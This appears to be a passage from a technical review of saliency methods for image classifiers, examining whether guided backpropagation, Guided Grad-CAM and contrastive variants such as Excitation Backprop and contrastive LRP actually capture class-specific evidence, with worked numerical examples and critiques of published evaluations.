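Zheng and colleagues doubt that large activations explain the insensitivity. On VGG-16, they sent back signals from only the largest tenth of a layer's activations, and then from only the smallest tenth of its positive activations. The two maps clearly differed in how closely they matched the image when the signals came from lower layers, but not when they came from higher layers.

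Skip connections preserve even more of the network. Binder and colleagues randomised one late convolutional layer of a ResNet-34 and found that the 1,000 logits still correlated clearly with their old values, because the shortcut carried much of the signal past the random layer. A faithful map should hardly change in that case, so a large change would count against the method.

They also found that a different kind of test reversed the ranking. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation was much better than the gradient at finding the regions that mattered. Sixt and colleagues cite a stricter test, which removes the highest-ranked pixels and retrains the network from scratch. Guided backpropagation did worse than a random ranking of pixels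 in that test. The two results need not conflict, since the first test measures how an already trained network responds and the second measures how much information the remaining pixels hold for a new one.

The blurring test is evidence that guided maps show which regions a network responds to, but on photographs with one main object it cannot show whether the map is specific to the class.

The random-logit test also avoids the objection about partly preserved networks, because it randomises no weights. The map stays the same for both classes even though the weights into their logits differ in size and sign. The dark background may be correct for both, but that does not explain why the rest of the map is unchanged. Binder and colleagues would keep the weight test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation has any effect on a map, but stop using its scores to compare methods that pass.

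### Whether the task hides the effect

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that Adebayo and colleagues drew their conclusion from unsuitable images. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A random network may well respond to the digit, and a trained one should, so similar maps from the two networks could both be right. ImageNet photographs, with one centred object, pose a milder form of the same problem. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images are used to test it.

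They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should look somewhere else than a random one:

- They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. Its guided maps of whole digits clearly differed from those of a random network.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to MNIST digits, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy, and each network's guided map marked the object that it had to name.
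- They placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from the first of two groups of classes, which contained the espresso, so the baboon never counted. After fine-tuning, a ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy. Its guided map marked only the espresso, while a random network and one without the fine-tuning gave maps that marked both pictures.

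These results are evidence against the claim that guided maps are independent of the model. They rest on example pictures judged by eye, but the differences are the ones the tasks were designed to produce. The results also agree with Nie and colleagues' finding that trained convolutional layers remove background from the map.

Yona and Greenfeld's experiments do not show whether guided backpropagation is sensitive to class. Each experiment compared different networks, and a network trained to ignore baboons can learn to suppress them in layers that all its classes share. The guided map would then omit the baboon for every class. To test class sensitivity with the same pictures, one could train a single network to recognise both groups and compare its guided maps for "espresso" and "baboon". Yona and Greenfeld claim only that the weight test gives no reason to prefer the gradient to guided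 backpropagation.

### Later versions of the test

Researchers have kept the test but disagreed about how to run it, including whether to discard the maps' signs. According to Binder and colleagues, Sundararajan and Taly showed in 2018 that integrated gradients, which averages the gradient between a blank image and the real one, passes if researchers compare signed maps but fails if they take absolute values. Zheng and colleagues list three kinds of proposed change to the test: how to prepare the maps, which task to use, and repeated sampling to reduce the effect of noise.

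Later papers apply the original procedure to other kinds of network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both the weight and the label test to networks that find and name several objects in one image. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses cascading randomisation on a vision transformer and measures the change with absolute correlations, so the loss of sign that affected the first results remains. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists failed sanity checks among the common failures of attribution methods. The choice of sign or sampling matters less for guided backpropagation than for a noisy method, because its maps for two classes are nearly the same even before the weights are randomised.

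## Guided Grad-CAM: multiplying by a class-specific mask

If a guided map hardly depends on the class, one can leave it unchanged and get the class information from another map. Selvaraju and colleagues did this in the paper that introduced Grad-CAM by multiplying the guided map by the Grad-CAM map for the class, and they named the result Guided Grad-CAM.

### The procedure

The method takes one forward pass and two backward passes. The first backward pass uses true gradients and stops at the last convolutional layer, where it yields the Grad-CAM map $L^c$, the weighted sum of feature maps described earlier. The second applies the guided rule all the way to the pixels and yields the guided map $G^c$. Bilinear interpolation, which fills in smoothly changing values between grid points, then enlarges $L^c$ to the size of the image. The score of pixel $i$ is

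$$P^c_i = \mathrm{up}(L^c)_i \; G^c_i$$

where "up" stands for the enlargement. Because Grad-CAM ends with a ReLU, the enlarged map is never negative. It acts as a mask that can dim or erase parts of the guided map but cannot add anything to it.

Guided Grad-CAM takes its fine detail from guided backpropagation because Grad-CAM's own mask is coarse. Earlier layers have finer grids, but when Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to successively earlier layers of a 200-layer ResNet, it stopped separating the cat from the dog once it passed a downsampling layer. The deconvnet worked about as well as guided backpropagation, but its maps had more artifacts.

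Guided Grad-CAM leaves Grad-CAM's own gradients unchanged, although its name can suggest otherwise. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues cite it as an example of changing the ReLU rule in the backward pass. Selvaraju and colleagues did separately test applying the guided rule while computing Grad-CAM's weights. Bounding-box error on ImageNet fell slightly, from 59.65% to 59.14%, but the maps became worse at distinguishing classes. With the deconvnet's rule, the error rose to 83.95%. The researchers concluded that negative gradients carry information about the class, which fits the earlier finding that DeepLIFT loses its class sensitivity when negative and positive evidence can no longer mix.

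### Where the class information comes from

Suppose an image has three regions, a cat, a dog and the background, and the guided map for "cat" gives them 0.50, 0.46 and 0.04. The mask for "cat", scaled between 0 and 1, is 0.9, 0.1 and 0. For "dog", the first two values are swapped in both the guided map and the mask.

| | Cat | Dog | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided map for "cat" | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
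| Mask for "cat" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Product | 0.45 | 0.046 | 0 |
| Guided map for "dog" × mask for "cat" | 0.414 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Guided map for "cat" × mask for "dog" | 0.05 | 0.414 | 0 |

Starting the guided pass from the wrong class makes little difference, since the cat still stands out, but using the wrong class's mask makes the explanation of "cat" highlight the dog. The cat's value is 1.09 times the dog's in the guided map and 9 times the dog's in the mask, so it is 9.8 times the dog's in the product. The mask alone would put 90% of the total on the cat, and the guided map raises this to 91%.

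Fine detail comes from the guided map, because the enlarged mask changes little from one pixel to the next. In VGG-16, one cell of the 14 × 14 grid corresponds to 16 pixels of the image, so even if the mask falls from 0.9 in one cell to 0.1 in the next, the enlarged version changes by only 0.05 per pixel. Suppose two neighbouring pixels, one on the edge of a stripe and one on plain fur, have guided values of 0.8 and 0.1 and mask values of 0.90 and 0.85. Their products are 0.72 and 0.085, and nearly all of that contrast is due to the guided values.

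### Could people name the class?

To find out whether the mask helps people read the maps, Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 and AlexNet on PASCAL VOC 2007 and chose validation images with exactly two labelled categories. They made four kinds of map for each of 90 pairs of image and category, and showed them to 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers saw each map without the photograph and chose which of the two categories it depicted. Each map received nine answers.

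| Map | Correct without the mask | Correct with the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 44.44% | 61.23% |
| Deconvnet | 53.33% | 60.37% |

An earlier version of the paper gives 61.23% for the masked deconvnet as well.

The workers chose between two options, so guessing would score 50%. Guided backpropagation's 44.44% is what one would expect if the two objects look equally prominent, and it does not mean that the maps point to the wrong class. If the nine workers who saw each map tended to agree, the test had closer to 90 independent trials than 810, and a guesser's score would typically differ from 50% by about five points.

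The mask clearly helped, but workers still named the wrong category almost four times in ten. The two methods differ by nearly nine points without the mask and by less than one point with it. This agrees with the arithmetic above and suggests that the mask determines most of what workers could tell about the class. Because the study did not test Grad-CAM alone, it does not show whether the fine detail helped workers recognise the object, or whether a coarse heatmap laid over the photograph would have worked better.

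### Which network people trusted

A second study tested whether maps help people pick the more reliable of two networks. VGG-16 is the better classifier on PASCAL, with a mean average precision of 79.09 against 69.20 for AlexNet. Selvaraju and colleagues used only images that both networks had classified correctly, so workers could not judge the networks by their predictions. They showed 54 workers a map from each network, in varying order, together with the predicted category. The workers rated the networks from −2 (AlexNet clearly more reliable) to +2 (VGG-16 clearly more reliable).

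The average was +1.00 with guided maps and +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. The paper presents this as evidence that Guided Grad-CAM helps people trust the better network. The increase of 0.27 is modest, and the paper gives no margin of error. The +1.00 is more informative, because it shows that workers already preferred VGG-16 when they saw only guided maps, which did not let workers identify the class in the other study.

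They may have been judging how the pictures looked. AlexNet's first layer has 11 × 11 pixel filters, while VGG-16's are 3 × 3, so one network's guided maps could look crisper than the other's for reasons unrelated to accuracy. One pair of networks is not enough to separate these explanations. A better test would include a pair in which the less accurate network produces the crisper maps.

### Scores for the mask and scores for the product

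Most of the localisation results in the paper are for Grad-CAM alone. On ImageNet with VGG-16, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM maps were wrong for 56.51% of the images, compared with 61.12% for boxes based on the gradient. In a pointing game that also gave credit for rejecting absent classes, Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and the contrastive version of Excitation Backprop scored 60.30%. Neither result applies to Guided Grad-CAM. The box test, for example, keeps the largest connected piece of a map, and the thin contours in a Guided Grad-CAM map would probably break into many pieces.

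The product did take part in two other tests:

| | Guided backpropagation | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean value inside the box ÷ mean value outside | 2.32 | 3.27 | 6.38 |
| Rank correlation with occlusion | 0.168 | 0.254 | 0.261 |

The first row comes from image captioning. The DenseCap network captioned five regions of each image and supplied a box for each. Selvaraju and colleagues used a different captioning network, trained on whole images, to map each caption back to the pixels. A flat map would have a ratio of 1.

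Most of the apparent advance in the product's ratio, 6.38, comes automatically from multiplication. If the guided map and the mask vary independently inside the box and outside it, their ratios multiply, giving 2.32 × 3.27, or about 7.6. The reported figure is somewhat lower, with a stated uncertainty of 0.99. Two maps that each favour a region will nearly always favour it more strongly when multiplied, whether or not the bright pixels within it are the ones the network used.

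The second row is closer to a test of that. An occlusion map records how much covering each patch of the image changes the class score. Over 2,510 PASCAL images, the product agreed with occlusion better than guided backpropagation did, but its correlation of 0.261 is still weak and only 0.007 higher than that of the mask alone. The test is also too coarse to check fine detail. Selvaraju and colleagues tried patches from 10 × 10 to 90 × 90 pixels and found 35 × 35 a good compromise, but a patch that size is more than two mask cells wide. Covering it removes a stripe, the fur around it and perhaps an ear, all at once.

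### From recognising a class to explaining its score

The naming study measures how well people can recognise an object in a map. A hand-drawn outline of the cat would score close to 100% despite having no connection to the network. A high score therefore does not prove that the highlighted pixels caused the logit.

A correct map could also fail the naming test. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, using image-search results in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. A worker who saw only a face could not tell whether the class was "doctor" or "nurse", yet the map was probably right about what the network used. In support of this, the network's accuracy on a gender-balanced test set rose from 82% to 90% after they added male nurses and female doctors, kept the number of images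 per class the same and retrained it.

A worker can recognize a class in a Guided Grad-CAM image even when that class had no influence on the network's decision. The same paper describes a photograph of a cat and a dog, altered imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "tiger cat" was about $6.5 \times 10^{-17}$, but the Grad-CAM map for that class still fell on the cat. The paper presents this as robustness. The map may well be correct about the logit for "tiger cat", and a worker would probably name the class correctly after the map was multiplied by the guided map. But that logit had no influence on the classification, so the resulting picture of a cat would not explain why the network chose "airliner".

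Testing a causal claim requires changing pixels and measuring the score. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes two standard ways to do this, deletion and insertion. Deletion works much like the earlier blurring test. Insertion adds the highest-ranked pixels to an uninformative image and records how quickly the class probability rises.

The less precise-looking map can score better on such tests. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compares Grad-CAM with a variant, Grad-CAM++, on 200 photographs of hand signs. The Grad-CAM++ maps fitted tightly around the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and some of its surroundings. When only the highlighted region remained visible, the network's confidence fell by an average of 97.40% for Grad-CAM++ and 53.71% for Grad-CAM. This comparison is biased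 against tight maps because they leave less of the image visible, but Grad-CAM also did better on deletion and insertion. The network seems to have used the whole hand. Guided Grad-CAM narrows the region much further, to contours, so its sharper maps are not necessarily more accurate.

A weakness of these tests is that their results depend on what replaces the removed pixels. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) found this by scoring maps of breast MRI scans under several replacement strategies.

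### When the mask covers too much or too little

Multiplying by the mask does little to separate the animals if the mask covers both. With mask values of 0.9 for the cat and 0.8 for the dog, the example above gives 0.45 and 0.368, almost the same balance as the guided map alone. This can happen when the animals touch, because a single cell may contain parts of both, or when they share features. In the earlier example in which fur counted towards both classes, Grad-CAM gave the dog 30% of the cat's value, and multiplying by the guided map leaves that share almost unchanged. The dog still appears faintly in the product, but in more detail than in the coarse map.

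A mask that misses an object has the opposite effect. A second cat with a guided value of 0.5 and a mask value of 0 disappears from the product, and the picture doesn't show that anything was removed. Selvaraju and colleagues show two such failures in a related experiment that used Grad-CAM maps as starting points for outlining objects. One map highlighted two people's faces but not their clothes, possibly because faces are the most distinctive part of a person. Another missed some bicycles, which may have been too thin for a 14 × 14 grid. Multiplying the first map by a guided map would leave two finely drawn faces, and a reader might conclude that the network ignored the clothes when their mask values were only lower.

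Part of the problem is that Grad-CAM computes its weights by averaging the gradients over all positions, which *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) notes discards spatial information. Suppose a feature supports the class in one cell, with a derivative of 1, and counts against it in another, with a derivative of −1. The average is 0, so the feature drops out of the mask in both places. This cannot happen at the last convolutional layer of a network like ResNet-50, where the derivative is the same at every position, but it can in VGG-16. Several later methods change the averaging step. Grad-CAM++, for example, weights the positive gradients separately. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) reports that this improves localisation when an image contains several objects of the class.

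### Texture inside the mask

Guided Grad-CAM works best when the competing answers depend on different parts of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a visual question-answering network what colour a fire hydrant with a yellow cap and a red base was. The map for "red" highlighted the base, the map for "yellow" highlighted the cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant. In another example, VGG-16 labelled an image of a volcano "sandbar". The maps showed that the network had based its answer on the foreground but could also locate the volcano. In both cases the useful information comes from the mask alone, and the guided map makes it easier to see what is in the highlighted region.

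The product is much less useful when the evidence for two classes is in the same pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that the Guided Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" highlights the animal's stripes, which they consider important for recognising that kind of cat. That is plausible, but the stripes also appear in the guided backpropagation map for "boxer", which is nearly identical to the one for "tiger cat". They appear in the "tiger cat" product because the mask keeps that region of the guided map, and the mask is too coarse to distinguish a stripe from the fur beside it.

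The same would apply to any other class whose mask covers the cat. ImageNet also has a "tabby" class, and if its mask and the "tiger cat" mask both cover the animal, the two products will show the same stripes, even if the network relies on the stripes for one class and on the shape of the ears for the other. This dependence on the guided map's texture is probably also why Guided Grad-CAM failed the randomisation tests that Grad-CAM passed.

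One can check for this by also plotting the product for a closely related class before interpreting the texture. If the stripes are equally bright in both maps, the maps are no evidence that the stripes led the model to favor one class over the other. Testing whether they did requires blurring the stripes, leaving the rest of the cat intact, and measuring whether the logit for "tiger cat" falls more than the logit for "tabby".

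## Subtracting the maps of competing classes

Guided Grad-CAM gets its class information from a second kind of map. Other methods use the small differences between the maps of two classes, subtracting one map from the other. The subtraction should remove any image details that both maps share and leave whatever depends on the class.

### A small difference between large values

In the example used for Guided Grad-CAM, the guided map for "cat" was 0.50 on the cat, 0.46 on the dog and 0.04 on the background. Let the map for "dog" be 0.46, 0.50 and 0.04. The cosine between the two maps is 0.997, so a viewer could hardly tell them apart. Yet the positive part of their difference lies entirely on the cat:

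$$\max\big(0,\; M_{\text{cat}} - M_{\text{dog}}\big) = (0.04,\ 0,\ 0)$$

The result is very sensitive to errors, meaning any differences between the maps that have nothing to do with the classes. An error of 0.02 is only 4% of the cat's original value, but it is half of the 0.04 that remains after subtraction. If the cat's value is 0.02 too low in one map and 0.02 too high in the other, the signal disappears. The same errors on the background, in the opposite directions, would make the background as bright as the cat should have been. A random network also produces such errors, since its guided maps for two meaningless classes are similar but not identical.

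Subtraction also requires both maps to be on the same scale. If every value in the dog map were 10% higher, the map would be (0.506, 0.55, 0.044), and subtracting it from the cat map would leave no positive values. Dividing each map by its own total fixes this, but the values of the difference then always add up to zero, so some are positive unless the maps are identical. Brightening the result for display can make an accidental difference look like a clear explanation.

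With ordinary gradients, comparing two classes takes a single backward pass, because the difference between their gradients is the gradient of $z_{\text{cat}} - z_{\text{dog}}$. Guided backpropagation is not linear, so it needs a pass for each class, and the difference between the two maps only partly reflects the difference between the logits. In the earlier example with three features, the weights for ears, muzzles and fur were 0.5, −0.2 and 0.5 for "cat" and −0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 for "dog". The true differences are 0.7, −0.7 and 0. If the backward ReLU removes the negative weights first, the differences are 0.5, −0.5 and 0. Fur correctly cancels in both cases, but a feature with weights of −0.2 for "cat" and −3 for "dog" would also have a difference of 0 after the ReLU, although it favours "cat" by 2.8.

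### Rival classes in segmentation

A 2016 method for weakly supervised segmentation subtracted guided maps to outline objects. In this task, the network must find the pixels of each class after training on labels that state only which classes an image contains. The designers fine-tuned VGG-16 on 10,582 images from PASCAL VOC 2012, with a separate yes-or-no output for each of 20 classes. Their procedure has five steps:

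1. Select as candidates all classes with a score above 0.5, and at least the top three.
2. For each candidate, run a guided backward pass to several intermediate layers. At each position, keep the largest absolute value across the channels.
3. Enlarge these maps to the size of the image and subtract the other candidates' maps from the target's.
4. Average the results over the layers and over several sizes of the input image.
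5. Refine the outlines with a conditional random field, a model that encourages nearby pixels of similar colour to share a label.

Stopping the backward pass at intermediate layers already made the maps of different classes less similar, though their regions still overlapped. This fits the averaging account of class insensitivity, in which the backward signal resembles the image more with each layer it passes through. The fourth convolutional block gave the best outlines of any single block, but combining the third, fourth and fifth did better. The best combination of input sizes was 400, 500 and 600 pixels.

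The method reached a mean IoU of 44.1%, compared with 33.8% for Simonyan and colleagues' gradient maps refined by the same kind of random field. The full system beat earlier weakly supervised methods by 2.1 points on the validation images and 4.5 on the test images, even though one competitor had trained on about 70 times as many images. A method that also used information about object size did about equally well.

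The ten-point gain over the gradient maps reflects changes to the layers, input sizes and backward rule as well as subtraction. Separate tests give better evidence that subtraction helps. It improved the outlines for every number of competing classes tried, and four candidates worked best. The guided rule also beat ordinary backpropagation. These results show that the differences between guided maps help to separate objects, at least at intermediate layers. They don't show whether the highlighted pixels caused the score, and the random field can correct a rough map before it is measured.

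### Subtracting a negated classifier

The segmentation method needs a list of plausible competing classes. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by constructing a competing output for each class. For an "elephant" output, they create a "non-elephant" output by negating the incoming weights. They then subtract the "non-elephant" map from the "elephant" map and set negative values to zero.

Their method, Excitation Backprop, uses the z+ rule. Let $P_0$ be a row vector that selects the class, and let each later matrix $P_k$ hold the shares that the rule gives to the units of one layer. If $\bar P_1$ holds the shares for the negated top-layer weights, the contrastive map is

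$$C - \bar C = P_0\,(P_1 - \bar P_1)\,P_2 \cdots P_{n-1}$$

The rule is linear for a fixed image, so we can subtract one class's signal from the other's at the top of the network and propagate the difference down in a single pass. The shares add up to one, so the two signals start on the same scale.

In the example with ears, muzzles and fur, the ears have a total activation of 4 on the cat, the muzzle 4 on the dog, and the fur 4 on each animal. With the weights for "cat", the positive contributions are 2 from the ears and 4 from the fur, so the ears get one third of the score and the fur two thirds. Half of the fur's share falls on the dog, which leaves two thirds of the map on the cat and one third on the dog. Only the muzzle has a negative weight, so the map for "not cat" lies entirely on the dog. Subtracting it from the map for "cat" gives +2/3 on the cat and −2/3 on the dog, so only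 the cat has a positive value.

Subtracting the maps therefore brings negative weights back into the explanation, but only those in the top layer. The subtraction uses the muzzle's negative weight, which guided backpropagation discards, to cancel the dog's fur in the map.

Subtraction can also undo some of the convergence that makes z+ maps look alike. In the earlier example with the matrix $A$, the signals for "cat" and "dog" after three layers were (14, 13) and (13, 14). Their difference is (1, −1), the same as at the start. The difference becomes unusable only when it is so small compared with the shared part that errors exceed it. Zhang and colleagues stopped their pass at an intermediate layer, chosen for each network using separate images, which limits how far the signals converge.

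They compared several methods in the pointing game on PASCAL and on COCO, a larger collection of everyday scenes with 80 object categories. The method labeled "Deconv" in their table is guided backpropagation, the improved version of deconvolution from Springenberg and colleagues. The table below gives the accuracy on the difficult images, in which the object is small and another class is present.

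| Method | PASCAL, VGG-16 | PASCAL, GoogLeNet | COCO, VGG-16 | COCO, GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image centre | 42.6% | 42.6% | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| Gradient | 56.8% | 61.4% | 30.7% | 36.3% |
| Guided backpropagation | 52.8% | 49.4% | 30.8% | 27.9% |
| Excitation Backprop | 55.1% | 60.4% | 32.5% | 37.1% |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 66.8% | 72.3% | 44.2% | 48.3% |

Contrast adds between 11 and 12 points in every column. On PASCAL with GoogLeNet, the plain guided map beats pointing at the centre by only seven points.

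Zhang and colleagues applied the same contrast to other methods, including guided backpropagation. They computed one map for the class and one for its negation, divided each by its total, and subtracted the second from the first. With GoogLeNet, accuracy on the difficult PASCAL images rose from 49.4% to 67.7%, above the gradient's 61.4%. Dividing by the totals had already removed any difference purely of scale, so the guided backward pass must carry information about where the class is.

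A network with a single hidden layer suggests why this works so well. The guided map for a class contains the active filters with positive output weights, and the map for its negation contains those with negative ones. Subtracting the second map from the first gives exactly the gradient, provided the maps keep their signs and are not rescaled. In the earlier example with two pixels, the guided map for class A was (1.71, 0.71), and the map for its negation is (0.71, −0.71). Their difference is the gradient for A, (1, 1.41). The equality fails in a deep network because the backward ReLU acts again at each layer, and Zhang and colleagues also took absolute values before subtracting. Still, negating the class recovers some of the evidence that the backward ReLU had removed.

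This subtraction does not help some other methods. A gradient and its negation have the same absolute values, so subtracting one set of absolute values from the other gives zero everywhere. For class activation maps, which are related to Grad-CAM, the negated map is the original with its signs reversed, so subtracting it does not move the highest point.

Scaling also mattered a lot for Excitation Backprop itself. The full contrastive method scored 70.6% in this comparison, slightly less than in the main table. Without the step that makes each unit's shares add up to one, it scored 41.6%, worse than pointing at the centre. Normalising only the two finished maps raised the score to 58.1%.

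Contrast also narrows the map, which is why it worsened the boxes for dominant objects in the test described earlier. Guided backpropagation and the gradient both had an error of 41.6% on that test. Results were similar in a test of matching phrases to regions of a photograph. With contrast, the top-ranked region was correct for 21.2% of the small objects instead of 15.0%, but the figure for all objects fell from 28.5% to 26.2%. When Zhang and colleagues counted the top five regions, contrast raised the figure for clothing from 37.7% to 47.6% and lowered it for people from 68.6% to 63.5%. Subtraction seems to help most when the target is small and next to something more prominent.

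Subtracting the maps cannot correct what the network has learned. The contrastive map for "sink" highlighted the faucet, and the one for "skis" highlighted the poles. These objects usually appear together, so the network can use one as evidence for the other.

### Contrast in layer-wise relevance propagation

In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) applied the idea to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). They first generated LRP maps for each image's top three classes and for a random mixture of ten classes. The four maps were almost identical on AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet.

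Their remedy, contrastive LRP, starts from a property that guided backpropagation lacks. LRP conserves its score, so the pixel values add up to the logit. If one sends the same score back from the target and from its rival, the two maps $R$ and $R_{\text{dual}}$ have the same total and need no rescaling:

$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max\big(0,\; R - R_{\text{dual}}\big)$$

Gu and colleagues tried two ways of representing the competing classes. The first spreads the target's score evenly over all the other classes, and the second negates the target's weights, as Zhang and colleagues did. On photographs with zebras and elephants, plain LRP marked both animals whichever one was the target. Both contrastive versions marked only the target animal, even when there were herds of each.

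They then measured the maps on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In a stricter pointing game, they kept the strongest pixels up to a threshold share of the map's total and counted a hit if those pixels lay inside the object's box. Contrastive LRP was much more accurate than LRP at all thresholds. It generally beat guided backpropagation too, except on VGG-16 at high thresholds.

In another test, they covered a 9 × 9 patch around the highest point of each map with average pixel values and recorded how far the true class's score fell.

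| Patch chosen by | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.0766 | 0.0809 |
| Gradient | 0.1716 | 0.3760 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.1843 | 0.4480 |
| LRP | 0.1624 | 0.3713 |
| Contrastive LRP, all other classes | 0.2093 | 0.3844 |
| Contrastive LRP, negated weights | 0.2030 | 0.3913 |

On VGG-16, guided backpropagation found the most influential patch by a clear margin without subtracting a competing class's map. This is good evidence that the peak of a guided map matters to the network, but weak evidence that the peak is specific to the target class. Covering a strong contour could lower the scores of many classes, and the test recorded only the target's score. Subtracting the fall in a competing class's score from the fall in the target's would have shown whether the patch favoured the target.

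Gu and colleagues compared maps in this way for hidden units, using a photograph of a toyshop and eight active units in the first dense layer of VGG-16. Plain LRP gave nearly the same map for all eight, while the contrastive maps highlighted different toys, including a lion, a gorilla and a panda. They then covered the patch selected from each unit's map and recorded the change in all eight units. The largest fall was often in the unit whose patch was covered. Two units that both responded to a toy tiger had matching maps, and covering their patches had the same effects.

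Gu and colleagues report that contrastive maps of similar classes are still similar, and that maps can differ between classes without each one making visual sense for its class.

### Do guided maps contain class information?

Nie and colleagues concluded from their image-recovery proof that guided maps are unrelated to the network's decisions. In *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, Gu and Tresp (2019) argue instead that the maps do contain class information, but that the usual way of displaying them removes it.

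They fine-tuned VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC 2012 and selected validation images that contain several classes. For each image they drew a guided map for every class present and compared the maps in pairs. First they reduced each map to a pattern of zero and non-zero pixels and counted how many pixels agreed. The scores were all close to 1, so the maps of different classes cover almost the same pixels. Then they compared the average values $m_1$ and $m_2$ of the two original maps:

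$$\text{Avg-Diff} = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{\max(m_1, m_2)}$$

The results ranged from 0 to 0.8. Gu and Tresp conclude that two classes' guided maps differ in their values, though not in which pixels they include. Normalising each map for display hides this difference.

Avg-Diff does not support all the conclusions drawn from it, because it detects differences in the maps' overall strength, while class localisation needs a difference in pattern. The maps (0.50, 0.46, 0.04) and (0.10, 0.092, 0.008) have an Avg-Diff of 0.8, although the second is just the first divided by five and both would give the same explanation. The cat and dog maps at the start of this section have an Avg-Diff of 0, although they point to different animals.

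Zhang and colleagues' result for guided backpropagation is the stronger evidence, because they removed differences in strength before subtracting and the accuracy still rose by 18 points. Given this result and the segmentation results, "unrelated to the decisions" is too strong a description of guided maps from trained networks.

They do not contradict the image-recovery account, since a map can be mostly a copy of the image and still contain a little information about the class. Nie and colleagues' warning still holds for someone looking at a single map, because people who saw only guided maps named the right one of two classes 44% of the time.

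### The enhanced guided map

To bring out the class information, Gu and Tresp normalise two guided maps and keep the positive part of their difference. The main question is how to normalise. Dividing by a map's highest value makes the result depend on one pixel, which is often an outlier. Dividing by the sum of the whole map is steadier but can wipe out a colour channel. They therefore treat red, green and blue separately. If $s^k_r$ is the red channel of the map for class $k$ and $|s^k_r|$ is the sum of its values, the result for class $k$ against class $m$ is

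$$D^k_r = \max\left(0,\; \frac{s^k_r}{|s^k_r|} - \frac{s^m_r}{|s^m_r|}\right)$$

with the same rule for green and blue.

Suppose the red channel holds 10% of the cat map's total and 40% of the dog map's. Its values in the cat map are 0.08 on the cat and 0.02 on the dog, and in the dog map they are 0.16 on the cat and 0.24 on the dog. Normalising only the whole maps and then subtracting the dog map from the cat map gives −0.08 on the cat and −0.22 on the dog. Both are negative, so the red channel goes blank. Normalising the red channel by itself in each map changes its values to (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6), and subtracting then leaves a positive difference of 0.4 on the cat.

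If the network relies on red much more for one class than for the other, normalising by channel removes that difference. It also gives a channel with hardly any signal the same weight as the strongest one, which can amplify errors.

Gu and Tresp say that their method explains the difference between the logits, and that this is the exact reason why the network prefers one class. The first claim is roughly right, but the second is overstated. As the example of the weights −0.2 and −3 showed, the backward ReLU can delete evidence that separates the classes before the subtraction. The rescaling also means that the size of a pixel's value no longer shows how much the pixel affects the logits.

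### Tests on adversarial images

Gu and Tresp tested the enhanced maps on adversarial images, which they made by attacking a trained VGG-16 on ImageNet validation images. They used the fast gradient sign method, as Nie and colleagues had, the basic iterative method, which takes many small such steps, and the Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for a nearly imperceptible change.

Gu and Tresp compared the map for the predicted class before and after each attack. They argue that a map should change when the decision does, and their enhanced map did. For a correctly classified sheepdog, it marked the head, but after the attack it marked the background and parts of the body. The maps of the other methods looked the same in both cases, which might count as a strength because they still find the object.

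Failed attacks are a useful control because they change the pixels but not the network's answer. In a photograph of a vulture, the enhanced map still highlighted the head after a failed attack, but it highlighted the wings after a successful attack made the network classify the bird as a kite. The map therefore did not simply react to any change in the pixels. This is better evidence than the panda example of Nie and colleagues, which had no such control, though it still rests on a few selected pictures.

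The researchers also took images altered by the Carlini and Wagner attack and disturbed the pixels that each map ranked highest. If the attack depends on those pixels, disturbing them should restore the correct answer. Disturbing the pixels ranked highest by the enhanced guided map restored accuracy better than using the other maps. Disturbing too many pixels made accuracy fall again because it also removed parts of the real object.

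This test favours the enhanced map for a reason that has little to do with how well it explains the classification. An ordinary guided map ranks the vulture's contours highest, so disturbing its top pixels damages the evidence for the correct answer. If a map highlights the background instead, disturbing its top pixels leaves the vulture intact. Such a map could do well just by avoiding the object, since small adversarial changes are often fragile. A fairer comparison would also disturb random pixels outside the object.

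Gu and Tresp note that extending the method to other kinds of map depends on the two classes' maps covering nearly the same pixels, as guided maps do. They also assume that the attacker does not know about the method, because others have shown that it is possible to manipulate attribution maps.

### Removing what confused classes share

In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) applied contrast to Grad-CAM and related methods. They did not test guided backpropagation or contrastive LRP, so their scores are not direct evidence about either. However, their test for class sensitivity would work for any map.

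For each image, the evaluation takes the top 5% of pixels in each of the maps for the network's first and second choices, and computes the share of these pixels that the two maps have in common. A one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test then checks whether the median overlap is below 50%. This is a lenient standard, since two maps of random noise would share about 5%.

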